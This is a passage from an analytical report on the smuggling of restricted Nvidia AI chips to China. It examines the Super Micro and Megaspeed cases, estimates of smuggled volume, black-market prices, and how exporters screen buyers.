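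According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which court papers call only "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, which passed them on to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Company-1 was based in Thailand and that the servers went to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba denies receiving them.

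Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say explicitly that at least $510 million of servers reached China between late April and mid-May 2025, a figure that covers only those few weeks of the scheme. Epoch AI quotes a passage of the indictment alleging that Company-1 lacked the capacity to store or use what it bought and that "most" of the servers went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of equipment was diverted. The $2.5 billion in newspaper headlines about servers reaching China is the top of that range.

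The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned in 2024 and 2025 came from Company-1. Super Micro's compliance staff grew suspicious as the orders increased, so they put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space.

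The auditors would also expect to see servers, so prosecutors say the defendants filled a rented warehouse with non-working replicas, using thousands over the course of the scheme. Super Micro's auditors visited in August 2025. When the Commerce Department planned an end-use check for December 2025, Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas again. They used the hairdryer mentioned earlier to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work.

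In October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The court is due to sentence him in September 2027. His plea makes it more likely that the scheme existed roughly as alleged, but it does not prove the charges against the others. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court set his trial for 2 November 2026. Chang is a fugitive. In mid-November, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* still described the allegations as not established in court.

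Super Micro's chief executive said that the three people involved had deceived the company, which has cut ties with them. In August 2026, after an independent review, the company said that its current senior management had not known of the scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. Singapore is separately investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. Its home affairs ministry complained on 13 November that Super Micro had given only limited cooperation, which the company disputes.

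### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business, rents out computing power. Unlike a shell company, it had an obvious use for large numbers of chips. Bloomberg found, in reporting quoted by Epoch AI, that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it counted the equivalent of about 86,000 chips.

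The gap is 50,000 chips, more than a third of the imports. Megaspeed might have moved the missing chips to China. The gap could also have innocent causes, such as equipment in storage or at a site the inspectors did not visit, and nobody has publicly shown where the chips are. Epoch AI therefore treats the evidence as weaker than an indictment, and its estimate allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted no chips.

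Investigators are also looking at who owns Megaspeed. If it secretly had a Chinese parent company, some of the sales could have been illegal under the headquarters test, even if every chip is still in Malaysia. Renting the chips to Chinese customers, by contrast, was generally lawful at the time.

A joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments on 17 November 2026 gave a rare account of the Megaspeed inquiry. Commerce opened it in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring the chip trade, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) adds that the Justice Department later took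 the lead in the criminal investigation.

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* reports that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. BIS can list companies on the basis of such a risk without proving a crime. One of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean unit of Alibaba. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

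Megaspeed says it runs a lawful business and complies with US export controls, and it has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. Nvidia has pointed to a new board committee that will oversee export compliance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was not satisfied, and in The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) he asks whether Nvidia knew its client and made a robust effort to prevent leaks.

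The listing also set off a dispute over whether it covers chips made abroad. BIS adds a footnote to some companies' listings that extends US jurisdiction to more foreign-made goods, but it left the footnote out for Megaspeed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the listing would therefore do almost nothing, because TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. A BIS spokesman replied that sending Megaspeed any advanced AI chip was now unlawful wherever it was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS seems to be right about advanced AI chips, because a separate foreign direct product rule already covers them worldwide, as Tom's Hardware notes. Any gap would concern weaker chips.

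The delay is harder to defend. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and BIS listed the company 17 months later. In the meantime, another supplier who checked the Entity List would not have found Megaspeed on it. Before that listing, BIS had last added new names in October 2025.

### What trade and procurement records show

Criminal cases tend to concern large or careless schemes. C4ADS (2026), an American research organisation that investigates illicit networks, published a study on 9 September 2026 that started instead from Chinese government records, trade data from Southeast Asia and company registers. The study identified three pathways.

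Some restricted chips have gone directly to Chinese universities and research institutes, which procured at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Companies without credentials supplied the chips as part of multimillion-dollar contracts for other things. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. The chips averaged about $30,000 each, no more than the rough 2023–24 H100 price used earlier in this report. That would be surprising if every smuggled chip sold at double the normal price, but the total mixes different products, and prices inside a bundled contract may be unreliable.

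C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted chips that went from Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average. That is close to the price of one eight-chip server, so these look like small, repeated consignments.

The last pathway is hidden ownership, and the example is Megaspeed, which C4ADS describes as having a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. C4ADS puts the company's imports at $4.6 billion. That figure measures purchases, most of which may have been lawful, so it cannot simply be added to the other two sums.

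The documented diversions therefore come to about $15 million, less than 1 percent of what Company-1 spent at Super Micro. C4ADS says that its findings almost certainly understate the real volume, because the procurement records cover about six months and the count includes only chips that a document names. The count would miss a scheme that calls its chips "adapters". Public records are thus a poor way to measure the total, but they include buyers whom the court cases miss. Heim says in The Wire China that research institutions and military users often run simulations on smaller clusters, which may need only a few dozen or a few thousand chips.

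### Who noticed, and how long it took

| Case | Alleged scale | Start | First known suspicion | First official announcement | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lui | More than $300 million | 2023 | Not public | October 2026 | Charged |
| Gatekeeper | $160 million, including failed attempts | October 2024 | February 2025 | December 2025 | One man and his company pleaded guilty, two men pleaded not guilty |
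| Super Micro | $2.5 billion in sales, of which at least $510 million reached China | About October 2023 | Compliance holds, date not public | March 2026 | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one fugitive |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 chips unaccounted for | 2023 | 2024 | November 2026 | Under investigation, no charges |

In the three prosecuted cases, the seller's check on the end user was the first safeguard to fail. Manufacturers and dealers accepted allegedly false statements about who would use the chips, despite warning signs, some of them strong. The Super Micro case differs in that the company's own staff raised concerns, which more powerful colleagues allegedly played down.

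In these accounts, officials in the transit countries rarely discovered the cases. A badly described shipment at an American airport, followed by a tip, exposed Gatekeeper. Commerce's own monitoring led to Megaspeed. Prosecutors have not said publicly what first drew them to Lui, but they cite bank records, emails and shipping papers as evidence. Malaysia's trade ministry has since said that the country will not be a way around export controls, and the government plans to tell its data centres not to host or serve the seven listed companies.

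How quickly US authorities acted seems to have depended on where the chips were. In Gatekeeper, agents detained a shipment within about four months of the first purchase and emptied a warehouse three months after that. Those chips were still in the United States, where BIS can seize goods and send in an undercover agent. The Super Micro scheme allegedly ran for more than two years before the indictment, and prosecutors charged Lui about two years after the alleged sales. By then, US agents could not seize the chips that had reached China. Of the four cases, Gatekeeper is the only one in which accounts describe agents recovering hardware.

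Epoch AI observes that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender once can expose all their earlier deals. Late discovery still allows prosecutors to punish the people involved and close the route, though the buyer keeps the chips.

Gatekeeper also shows how much a case can depend on one informant. Erich Grunewald told The Wire China that the informant came forward "out of the goodness of their heart". A bipartisan bill in Congress would give people a financial reason to report violations as well. Grunewald wants BIS to be able to pay informants, perhaps with a share of the penalty. The Wire China notes that the agency has steadily lost employees since the start of 2025, so it may have fewer people to follow up on tips.

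## How many chips have been smuggled?

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, but several researchers have estimated the number. Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate in April 2026. It put the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), with a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, or roughly what Elon Musk's company xAI had at the time.

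It is also about a third of China's computing power. Epoch AI's figures imply that by then China had legally bought or produced about 1.2 million H100e. Smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of the Chinese total at the bottom of the range and more than half at the top. The estimate covers only chips physically in China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI made two estimates of the number of smuggled chips, one based on the chips that left lawful supply chains and the other on the dealers who sell them in China. A smuggled chip normally has to go through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree. Each model picks a random value for every uncertain quantity, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result, and the 90 percent interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent.

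### Starting from the diverted chips

The diversion model begins with a list of 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. The cases range from a college student with six chips to Super Micro, and together involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Super Micro accounts for about 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed for 111,000, so almost 90 percent of the known total comes from two cases, one of which has produced no charges.

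Epoch AI then makes two corrections. Some allegations may be false or exaggerated, so it assumes that reports are about 80 percent accurate. Journalists and investigators have also missed some of the trade, so it divides by the share of diverted computing power that they have detected:

total = known allegations × accuracy of reports ÷ share detected

With 25 percent detected, the estimate is 282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25, or about 902,000 H100e. Epoch AI's published median for this model is 530,000, mainly because the model does not count the two biggest cases in full. It counts between half and all of the Super Micro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. Using the midpoints reduces the known total from 282,000 to about 191,000 H100e.

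| Share detected | Counting every allegation in full | Using midpoints for Super Micro and Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,256,000 | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 902,000 | 612,000 |
| 60% | 376,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 282,000 | 191,000 |

The last column comes close to the diversion model's published 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The medians still differ, 612,000 against 530,000, which is unsurprising because midpoints only roughly approximate thousands of random draws.

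The share detected affects the estimate more than anything else in the table, and there is no direct evidence for it. Epoch AI based its median of about 25 percent partly on research on other crimes, where the detection rate is around 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because one discovery can expose many past deals. The main text of its report gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, but a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent. The difference affects only the low end of the estimate, since the large totals all come from low detection rates.

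Dividing by the detection rate also assumes that the known cases are a fair sample. At a rate of 25 percent, the method adds three undetected chips for every chip in a known case. But investigators may already have found the largest schemes. If so, the Super Micro indictment would be a reason to raise the assumed detection rate, and the true total would be lower than the estimate.

### Starting from the dealers

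The resale model multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI took the method from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

Grunewald and Fist estimated that there were 38 to 150 dealers, about half to double the roughly 70 sellers that the Wall Street Journal had found advertising online. The range allows for the possibility that some advertisers had nothing to sell and that some dealers didn't advertise. They assumed that each dealer sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year, based on orders described in the press.

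Multiplying the low ends of the ranges for dealers and chips per dealer gives fewer than 8,000 chips a year, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. Taking the geometric mean of each range (the square root of its low end times its high end) as a typical value gives about 75 dealers selling 1,560 chips each, or 118,000 chips a year.

Epoch AI kept these ranges for 2024 but widened its range for the number of dealers to 20–200 for 2025, when fewer reports gave a count. It also allowed for much larger dealers between April and July 2025, when the H20 ban gave Chinese buyers more reason to turn to smugglers. The Financial Times reported that one dealer, Gate of the Era, moved almost $400 million of chips in that period.

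Epoch AI assumes about 82 percent of the chips go through dealers, so it scales up the result to include buyers who bypass them. In the rough calculation for 2024, dividing 118,000 by 0.82 gives 144,000 chips. The full model covers both years and has a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Grunewald and Fist also tried to count the chips for sale on three Chinese online marketplaces, where they found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for the server listings and 400 for the card listings. If every listing had the average stock, the total would be 98,400 chips. They consider the data patchy and some of the listings probably fake, so the listings are better evidence that a market exists than of its size.

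### Combining the two results

Epoch AI averages the results of the two models, giving more weight to the diversion model because it is based on indictments with specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 looks too high at first, because an average of 530,000 and 700,000 that favours the lower number should be below their midpoint of 615,000.

This happens because Epoch AI averages individual random draws from the two models, not their medians, and both models produce a few very large totals. Suppose each model could give only 300,000, 500,000 or 1 million, with equal probability. Each has a median of 500,000. But if you draw one number from each and average them, the nine possible pairs have a median of 650,000, because a single large draw can pull up the average. Extreme averages are rarer than extreme draws, since both draws have to be extreme, so the combined interval is narrower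 than either model's own.

The narrower interval is justified only if the models' errors are independent, but the models share some evidence. Several of the same deals appear in both case lists, and some of the servers that the Financial Times saw on sale may have come from the alleged Super Micro scheme. This overlap makes the agreement between the models less reassuring, though it does not count chips twice, because Epoch AI averages the totals instead of adding them.

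### Earlier estimates

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The median would be about 10 percent of the computing power for training that China acquired that year. In their model, they gave some weight to smuggling by cloud companies in Southeast Asia as well as by dealers. Each of these companies might buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips and divert at least 40 percent of them. Grunewald and Fist warned that they had focused on how large-scale smuggling could succeed and had probably understated the difficulties.

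*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in spring 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, used the CNAS figure for 2024 and a similar simulation for 2025 to estimate a total of 452,000 H100e for the two years. Epoch AI put the results side by side in both units. The ranges in brackets are 90 percent intervals.

| | Earlier estimates | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
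| Chips, 2025 | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Chips, both years | CNAS and ChinaTalk: 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) |
| H100e, 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| H100e, both years | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

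Over both years, Epoch AI's median is 23 percent higher in chips but 47 percent higher in H100e. The gap is wider in H100e because the estimates assume different mixes of smuggled chips. An older A100 counts as about 0.3 H100e, while a B200, from the Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5. Epoch AI assumes fewer A100s in 2024 than CNAS did, and more Blackwell chips in 2025 than ChinaTalk did. ChinaTalk also counts all 140,000 of the CNAS chips as H100s in its total for both years, although the CNAS model included many A100s.

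These estimates are not independent, since ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on the CNAS work. They are also sensitive to news. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Super Micro charges became public.

The researchers have revised their expectations upwards before. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave even odds that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024. Their later median estimate for that year was 11 times as high. In the most favourable case for smugglers, CNAS (2023) expected about 4 percent of all AI chips made in 2025 to be smuggled into China. Epoch AI's central estimate of 3 percent is not far below that extreme case, though it is a share of the world's computing power rather than of chips made in one year.

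### A gap in the customs figures

Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't rely on prosecutors or dealers. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

If the missing $3.2 billion consisted of servers like those in the Super Micro case, it would equal about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all routes. The conversion is rough, because smugglers may declare false values and some of the servers may not have contained restricted chips. Two countries' trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as how each treats goods in transit. Still, a gap this large on one route would be surprising if only a few thousand chips had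 been smuggled in total.

### What black-market prices show

The estimates stop at the end of 2025. For 2026, the best public evidence is the price Chinese buyers pay for a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. The Next Web (2026), citing Reuters, reported that this price had risen from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to 7 million in April, and Benzinga added the US prices for both dates. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* cited the Financial Times for June prices.

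In November, a Washington Post correspondent asked for price quotes at an electronics market in Shenzhen, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. The Insider's *WP*, a Russian summary of the same article, adds one seller's price from two months earlier. The December figures come from the South China Morning Post, as cited in Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026).

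| Date | Price in China | US price | Price in China ÷ US price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | $500,000 | 1.1 | The Next Web, Benzinga |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | 1.8 | The Next Web, Benzinga |
| June 2026 | More than 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $550,000 (April price) | 2 | Tom's Hardware |
| September 2026 | $2 million | $500,000–600,000 | 3.3–4 | The Insider |
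| November 2026 | $3–3.4 million | $500,000–600,000 | 5–6.8 | Tom's Hardware |
| December 2026 | 22 million yuan ($3 million) | $770,000–1.2 million | 2.5–3.9 | Freedom Bunker |

The apparent fall in December comes from the sources using different US prices, as the price in China had barely changed. Some of the Chinese figures are asking prices, so buyers may have paid less.

The low premium in late 2025 suggests that smugglers could supply most buyers willing to pay slightly more than the normal price, which fits a large flow of chips. Grunewald and Fist similarly found that smuggled chips were not much more expensive in 2024 and arrived within weeks. Some buyers paid more. One broker's order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million came to $50,000 per chip, compared with about $35,000 per chip for H100 servers at public prices, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

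Enforcement probably explains part of the 2026 price increase. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* cites Reuters's sources, who attributed the jump to a smuggling crackdown that dried up black-market supply and to strong demand from Chinese technology companies. By June, Chinese customs was holding up chips that the United States had approved for sale, which left buyers with fewer alternatives. Even servers with the five-year-old A100 had roughly tripled in price since late 2025, to as much as $82,000. The November rule on renting chips abroad may have pushed more customers towards smugglers.

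A high premium therefore shows that chips are scarce relative to demand, but not how many are being smuggled in. Prices can rise even while smugglers deliver more, if demand grows faster than supply. Evidence on deliveries helps separate the two explanations. In December, resellers described waits of several weeks or longer, and one said that B300 servers had long been out of stock. That makes a real shortage likely, although the Post's correspondent had little trouble finding sellers offering them.

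Falling premiums would be just as ambiguous, since they could mean that smugglers had found new routes or that buyers had switched to Huawei chips or legal H200s. Prices can also get so high that customers give up, as one of the Shenzhen sellers told the Post.

High prices also make smuggling more profitable. A server that costs $1.2 million in the United States and sells for $3 million in China leaves smugglers $1.8 million to share before expenses, about six times the alleged gain per server in the Taiwanese case. Tougher enforcement can therefore raise prices for Chinese buyers while giving new smugglers a stronger reason to try.

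### Nvidia's denial

*Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a copy of a July 2025 Financial Times report, estimated that Chinese distributors had sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia processors in three months. The newspaper had seen contracts and spoken to people involved in the deals, but found no sign that Nvidia took part or knew. According to the report, Huang's claim in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion had long been Nvidia's position.

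For *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), a team from the US hardware review site Gamers Nexus travelled through Asia and spoke to middlemen, users and repair shops that handled the banned chips.

Nvidia may have had little evidence of smuggling, since it does not know where many chips go once resellers have them, and Grunewald and Fist argue that the law gives chip companies little reason to investigate further. It could therefore have truthfully reported no evidence even if large numbers of its chips were reaching China. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to play down the problem, since proof of widespread smuggling could lead to restrictions on more of its markets. However, it has said that illicit trade is a burden on its business.

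When a lawmaker asked at a House subcommittee hearing on 24 February whether chips were being smuggled, Peters (2026), the head of export enforcement at BIS, replied, "Simply put, yes, there is chip smuggling, it is going on" (reported in IANS 2026). Hsu had already pleaded guilty in the Gatekeeper case by then. The serious disagreement now is about the scale of smuggling, which Peters's answer did little to settle.

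Nvidia's emphasis has changed too. In April 2026 it called unlawful diversion "a recipe for failure", according to Invezz's *Nvidia B300 server prices in China surge amid supply crunch* (2026). Nvidia was arguing that smuggled chips are a bad purchase, not denying that people buy them.

### What would narrow the range

Better information about the two largest cases would narrow the estimate. Assuming 25 percent of smuggled chips are detected, the rough calculation gives a total of about 430,000 H100e if none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China and 790,000 if all of them did. Finding those chips, or proving where they went, would remove much of that uncertainty. A trial could also establish how much of the $2.5 billion of Super Micro equipment reached China.

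The detection rate is harder to estimate, because more prosecutions alone would not show how much smuggling prosecutors have missed. BIS could get a better estimate by checking a random sample of exported chips. If it could not find 150 out of 1,000, it could be 95 percent confident that between 13 and 17 percent of all such chips were missing. Investigators would still have to work out how many of the missing chips were in China, but they would no longer need to use a detection rate from research on tax evasion.

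To draw such a sample, BIS would need to know where each chip is supposed to be. Grunewald and Fist drafted a rule to collect this information. Owners would have to report to BIS whenever more than 100 controlled servers or boards changed location or owner within three months, if a foreign place or company was involved. Each report would include the serial numbers, the new owner's name and address, and whether any items were lost. The rule would not cover small sales. Smugglers could also lie, but investigators could compare a false report with what was on the site.

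Evidence from inside China would be more direct but is hard to get. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments limit BIS investigations there, and researchers who gather information locally risk retaliation. Grunewald and Fist contrast this with the war in Ukraine, where soldiers recovered Russian military equipment and researchers could trace the Western chips inside it. Researchers have no comparable way to examine the servers in a Chinese data centre.

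## Can exporters screen out false buyers?

Sellers can screen out careless front companies, but a buyer with a plausible business and forged leases often gets through. Screening is still worthwhile because it can stop a diversion before the chips leave.

### What a seller has to ask

BIS's general guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, dates from 1996 and advises sellers of any product under the EAR to look for red flags first. A seller who sees none may rely on what the customer says without verifying it. Otherwise, the seller must ask about the end use, end user and destination, then judge whether the answers explain the red flag. If doubts remain, the seller should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, for example in a licence application.

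The supplement lists 29 red flags. Many could apply to any trade, such as offering cash for an item normally bought on credit, declining routine installation, or naming a freight forwarder as the final destination. Another is an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business, and BIS gives the example of a small bakery ordering several lasers. Other flags came with the chip controls, such as a new customer that shares senior managers with a company on the Entity List.

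The ban on self-blinding prohibits a company from telling its sales staff to steer customers away from discussing where the goods will end up. A company also can't easily plead ignorance if one of its salespeople knew, because BIS can attribute an employee's knowledge to the firm. The legal definition of knowledge, which the law firm MassPoint PLLC quotes, lets investigators infer awareness from "conscious disregard" of known facts or "willful avoidance" of them.

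BIS added advice specifically for AI chips in BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published on 13 May 2025. It contains 11 more red flags, including:

- The customer never bought advanced chips before October 2022.
- The delivery address is a home, and the order is too large for personal use.
- The English version of the company's website differs suspiciously from the version in another language.
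- The seller cannot find out where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters.
- The data centre does not or cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space for the chips.

BIS also recommends checking when the customer was founded, getting a signed statement of the end use, and asking the data centre for written confirmation that it can run the equipment. It describes a site visit, or a visit by an independent auditor, as best practice. Much of this is advice, but a seller that ignored a published red flag would struggle to argue later that it had no reason to know.

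Some honest companies will show the same warning signs, since any AI company founded after 2022 has no earlier purchases to show. Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation, had no revenue in 2023 and more than $294 million in 2024, according to AP. Its assets grew roughly 90-fold in about a year, to almost $3 billion. A seller should have asked where the money came from, but a successful start-up in a booming industry might have produced similar accounts. Megaspeed has said there is no evidence that it exported chips illicitly.

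### Could the buyer plug them in?

Electricity offers a more objective test. The Thai company that allegedly fronted for Chinese buyers in the Super Micro case bought about $2.5 billion of servers. At roughly $31,000 per chip, that is about 80,000 chips. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip, so the calculation is:

80,000 chips × 1.275 kW = 102,000 kW = 102 MW

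A data centre also needs power for cooling and loses some in conversion. The last column adds an assumed 25 percent for this, but the actual amount varies with the building and the climate.

| Hardware | Power per chip | 80,000 chips | With cooling and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-chip H100 servers | 1.275 kW | 102 MW | 128 MW |
| GB200 racks (120 kW for 72 chips) | 1.67 kW | 133 MW | 167 MW |

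The count of 80,000 chips is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates the computing power in the case at about 141,000 H100 equivalents. If all of it came from B200s, there would be only about 56,000 chips, but each would draw around 1.8 kilowatts in its server, so the total would still be about 100 megawatts before cooling.

Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, identifies the buyer as a Bangkok company called OBON. US officials argue that Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space it needed. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation, so a new site of that size would have been news.

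An Nvidia spokesperson disagreed, telling reporters that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country was "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared". Nvidia added that a young company can borrow against its servers to help pay for things like data-centre space.

This argument has some merit, since companies do order chips before their buildings are finished. But a red flag only obliges the seller to ask questions. A start-up with a real plan should be able to produce a contract with a power company, a building permit or a signed lease, and the seller could deliver the servers in stages as the capacity comes online. Nvidia has a better defence for the earlier sales, because BIS did not publish the red flag about power until mid-May 2025. Prosecutors allege that by then at least $510 million of the servers had gone to China in only a few weeks.

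The test also has gaps. Defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly produced false leases, so a seller would have to confirm the capacity with the landlord or the power company rather than rely on the buyer. The test also catches only large orders. The 27 servers in the Lui case would need at most 275 kilowatts, which many ordinary data centres could supply. If a buyer split a larger order among twenty front companies, each ordering 4,000 H100s, each company would need about 5 megawatts, below the 10 megawatts at which BIS recommends extra scrutiny.

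Adding up the orders for a whole country would expose that kind of splitting, but Nvidia or BIS would have to do it because a single reseller cannot. Daniel Remler, a former head of AI policy at the State Department, told Bloomberg that he had never got a straight answer about how Southeast Asia could take so many chips without serving customers in China. Some of those customers may have been renting the chips lawfully, so a regional surplus doesn't prove smuggling.

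### Better checks, and someone to check them

Avellar and Grunewald propose three ways to strengthen screening and rate how reliably each would catch state-linked buyers, companies using shell firms, and brokers set up to serve forbidden customers. The ratings are their own judgement, because nobody has tested the methods against real smugglers.

Enhanced know-your-customer (KYC) checks are rated "medium". For high-risk orders, the seller would collect the names of the buyer's owners, directors and major shareholders, along with the address of every site where the chips will run. It would then check these with a commercial service such as WireScreen, which searches company records for links to restricted organisations, and file a form with BIS confirming that it had verified the owners and resolved any red flags. The results depend on the quality of the service's data, and the service cannot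 find an owner who isn't named in any public record.

Matching the customer's line of business to the order gets a "low" rating, because a moderately well-funded smuggler could defeat it alone. The checker compares the declared use with company registers, annual reports and accounts. This should catch an estate agent buying servers, and the name of Janford Realtor, the alleged front company in the Florida case, suggests that kind of business. It would be less useful against a cloud company, which has an obvious reason to buy chips. Avellar and Grunewald want auditors with local knowledge to do the checks, since the records can be hard to obtain and customers can falsify what they submit.

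They also rate audits of the seller's own checks "medium". BIS would accredit outside auditors to check whether a seller had investigated its customers and had not deliberately avoided learning about them. Selling more than a set number of restricted chips to one customer within 12 months could trigger the audit requirement. A seller might not mention such a customer, so a BIS computer system would compare the audit reports with licences and shipping records. If shipments to a customer passed the limit and no report existed, an official would follow up.

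The Taiwanese server case shows why outside auditors might help. Nvidia's requirements in that case were already close to the enhanced version, but people inside Nvidia and Super Micro allegedly helped the buyer get around them. Asking for more documents would not have solved that, but an auditor with no stake in the sale would at least have been one more person they had to deceive or bribe.

But an auditor can have a stake too. In the Super Micro case, a manager allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. If sellers choose and pay their auditors, lenient auditors will get more work, so BIS would need the power to withdraw accreditation and perhaps assign auditors itself. BIS's 2025 guidance recommends independent auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet, so sellers have to decide for themselves who qualifies.

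### Why the checks get weaker down the chain

The reseller at the end of the supply chain may be a small foreign firm that has no compliance staff and badly needs the sale. Grunewald and Fist therefore recommend that chip companies require their distributors to run the same checks, and that the companies report their efforts to BIS.

Nvidia could presumably make its partners say who their customers are, since it can halt their deliveries to a whole region. In late November 2026 it told partners including Dell and Super Micro to suspend deliveries of servers with its advanced AI processors to Southeast Asia, according to Thailand Business News' *Nvidia Freezes AI Server Deliveries to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries* (2026).

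A buyer's ownership is harder to check than its identity. The headquarters test requires a seller to know the buyer's ultimate parent, but a search of the Entity List doesn't reveal it, because the list names entities without showing who owns them.

BIS tried to fix part of this in September 2025 with its affiliates rule, which would extend restrictions to foreign companies that are at least 50 percent owned by listed ones, directly or through intermediaries. The rule adds together the stakes of different listed companies. In an example from National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026), it covers a buyer that is 30 percent owned by one listed company and 20 percent owned by another. It does not cover a company that a listed one controls only through board seats.

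BIS (2025) suspended the rule for a year in November 2025 and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, in line with the trade truce between the United States and China. For AI chips, the headquarters test already covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so the suspension matters more for listed companies based elsewhere. For example, an unlisted subsidiary of Megaspeed is not automatically subject to its parent's restrictions. Neither rule helps a seller when the buyer's registered owner is a nominee standing in for the real one.

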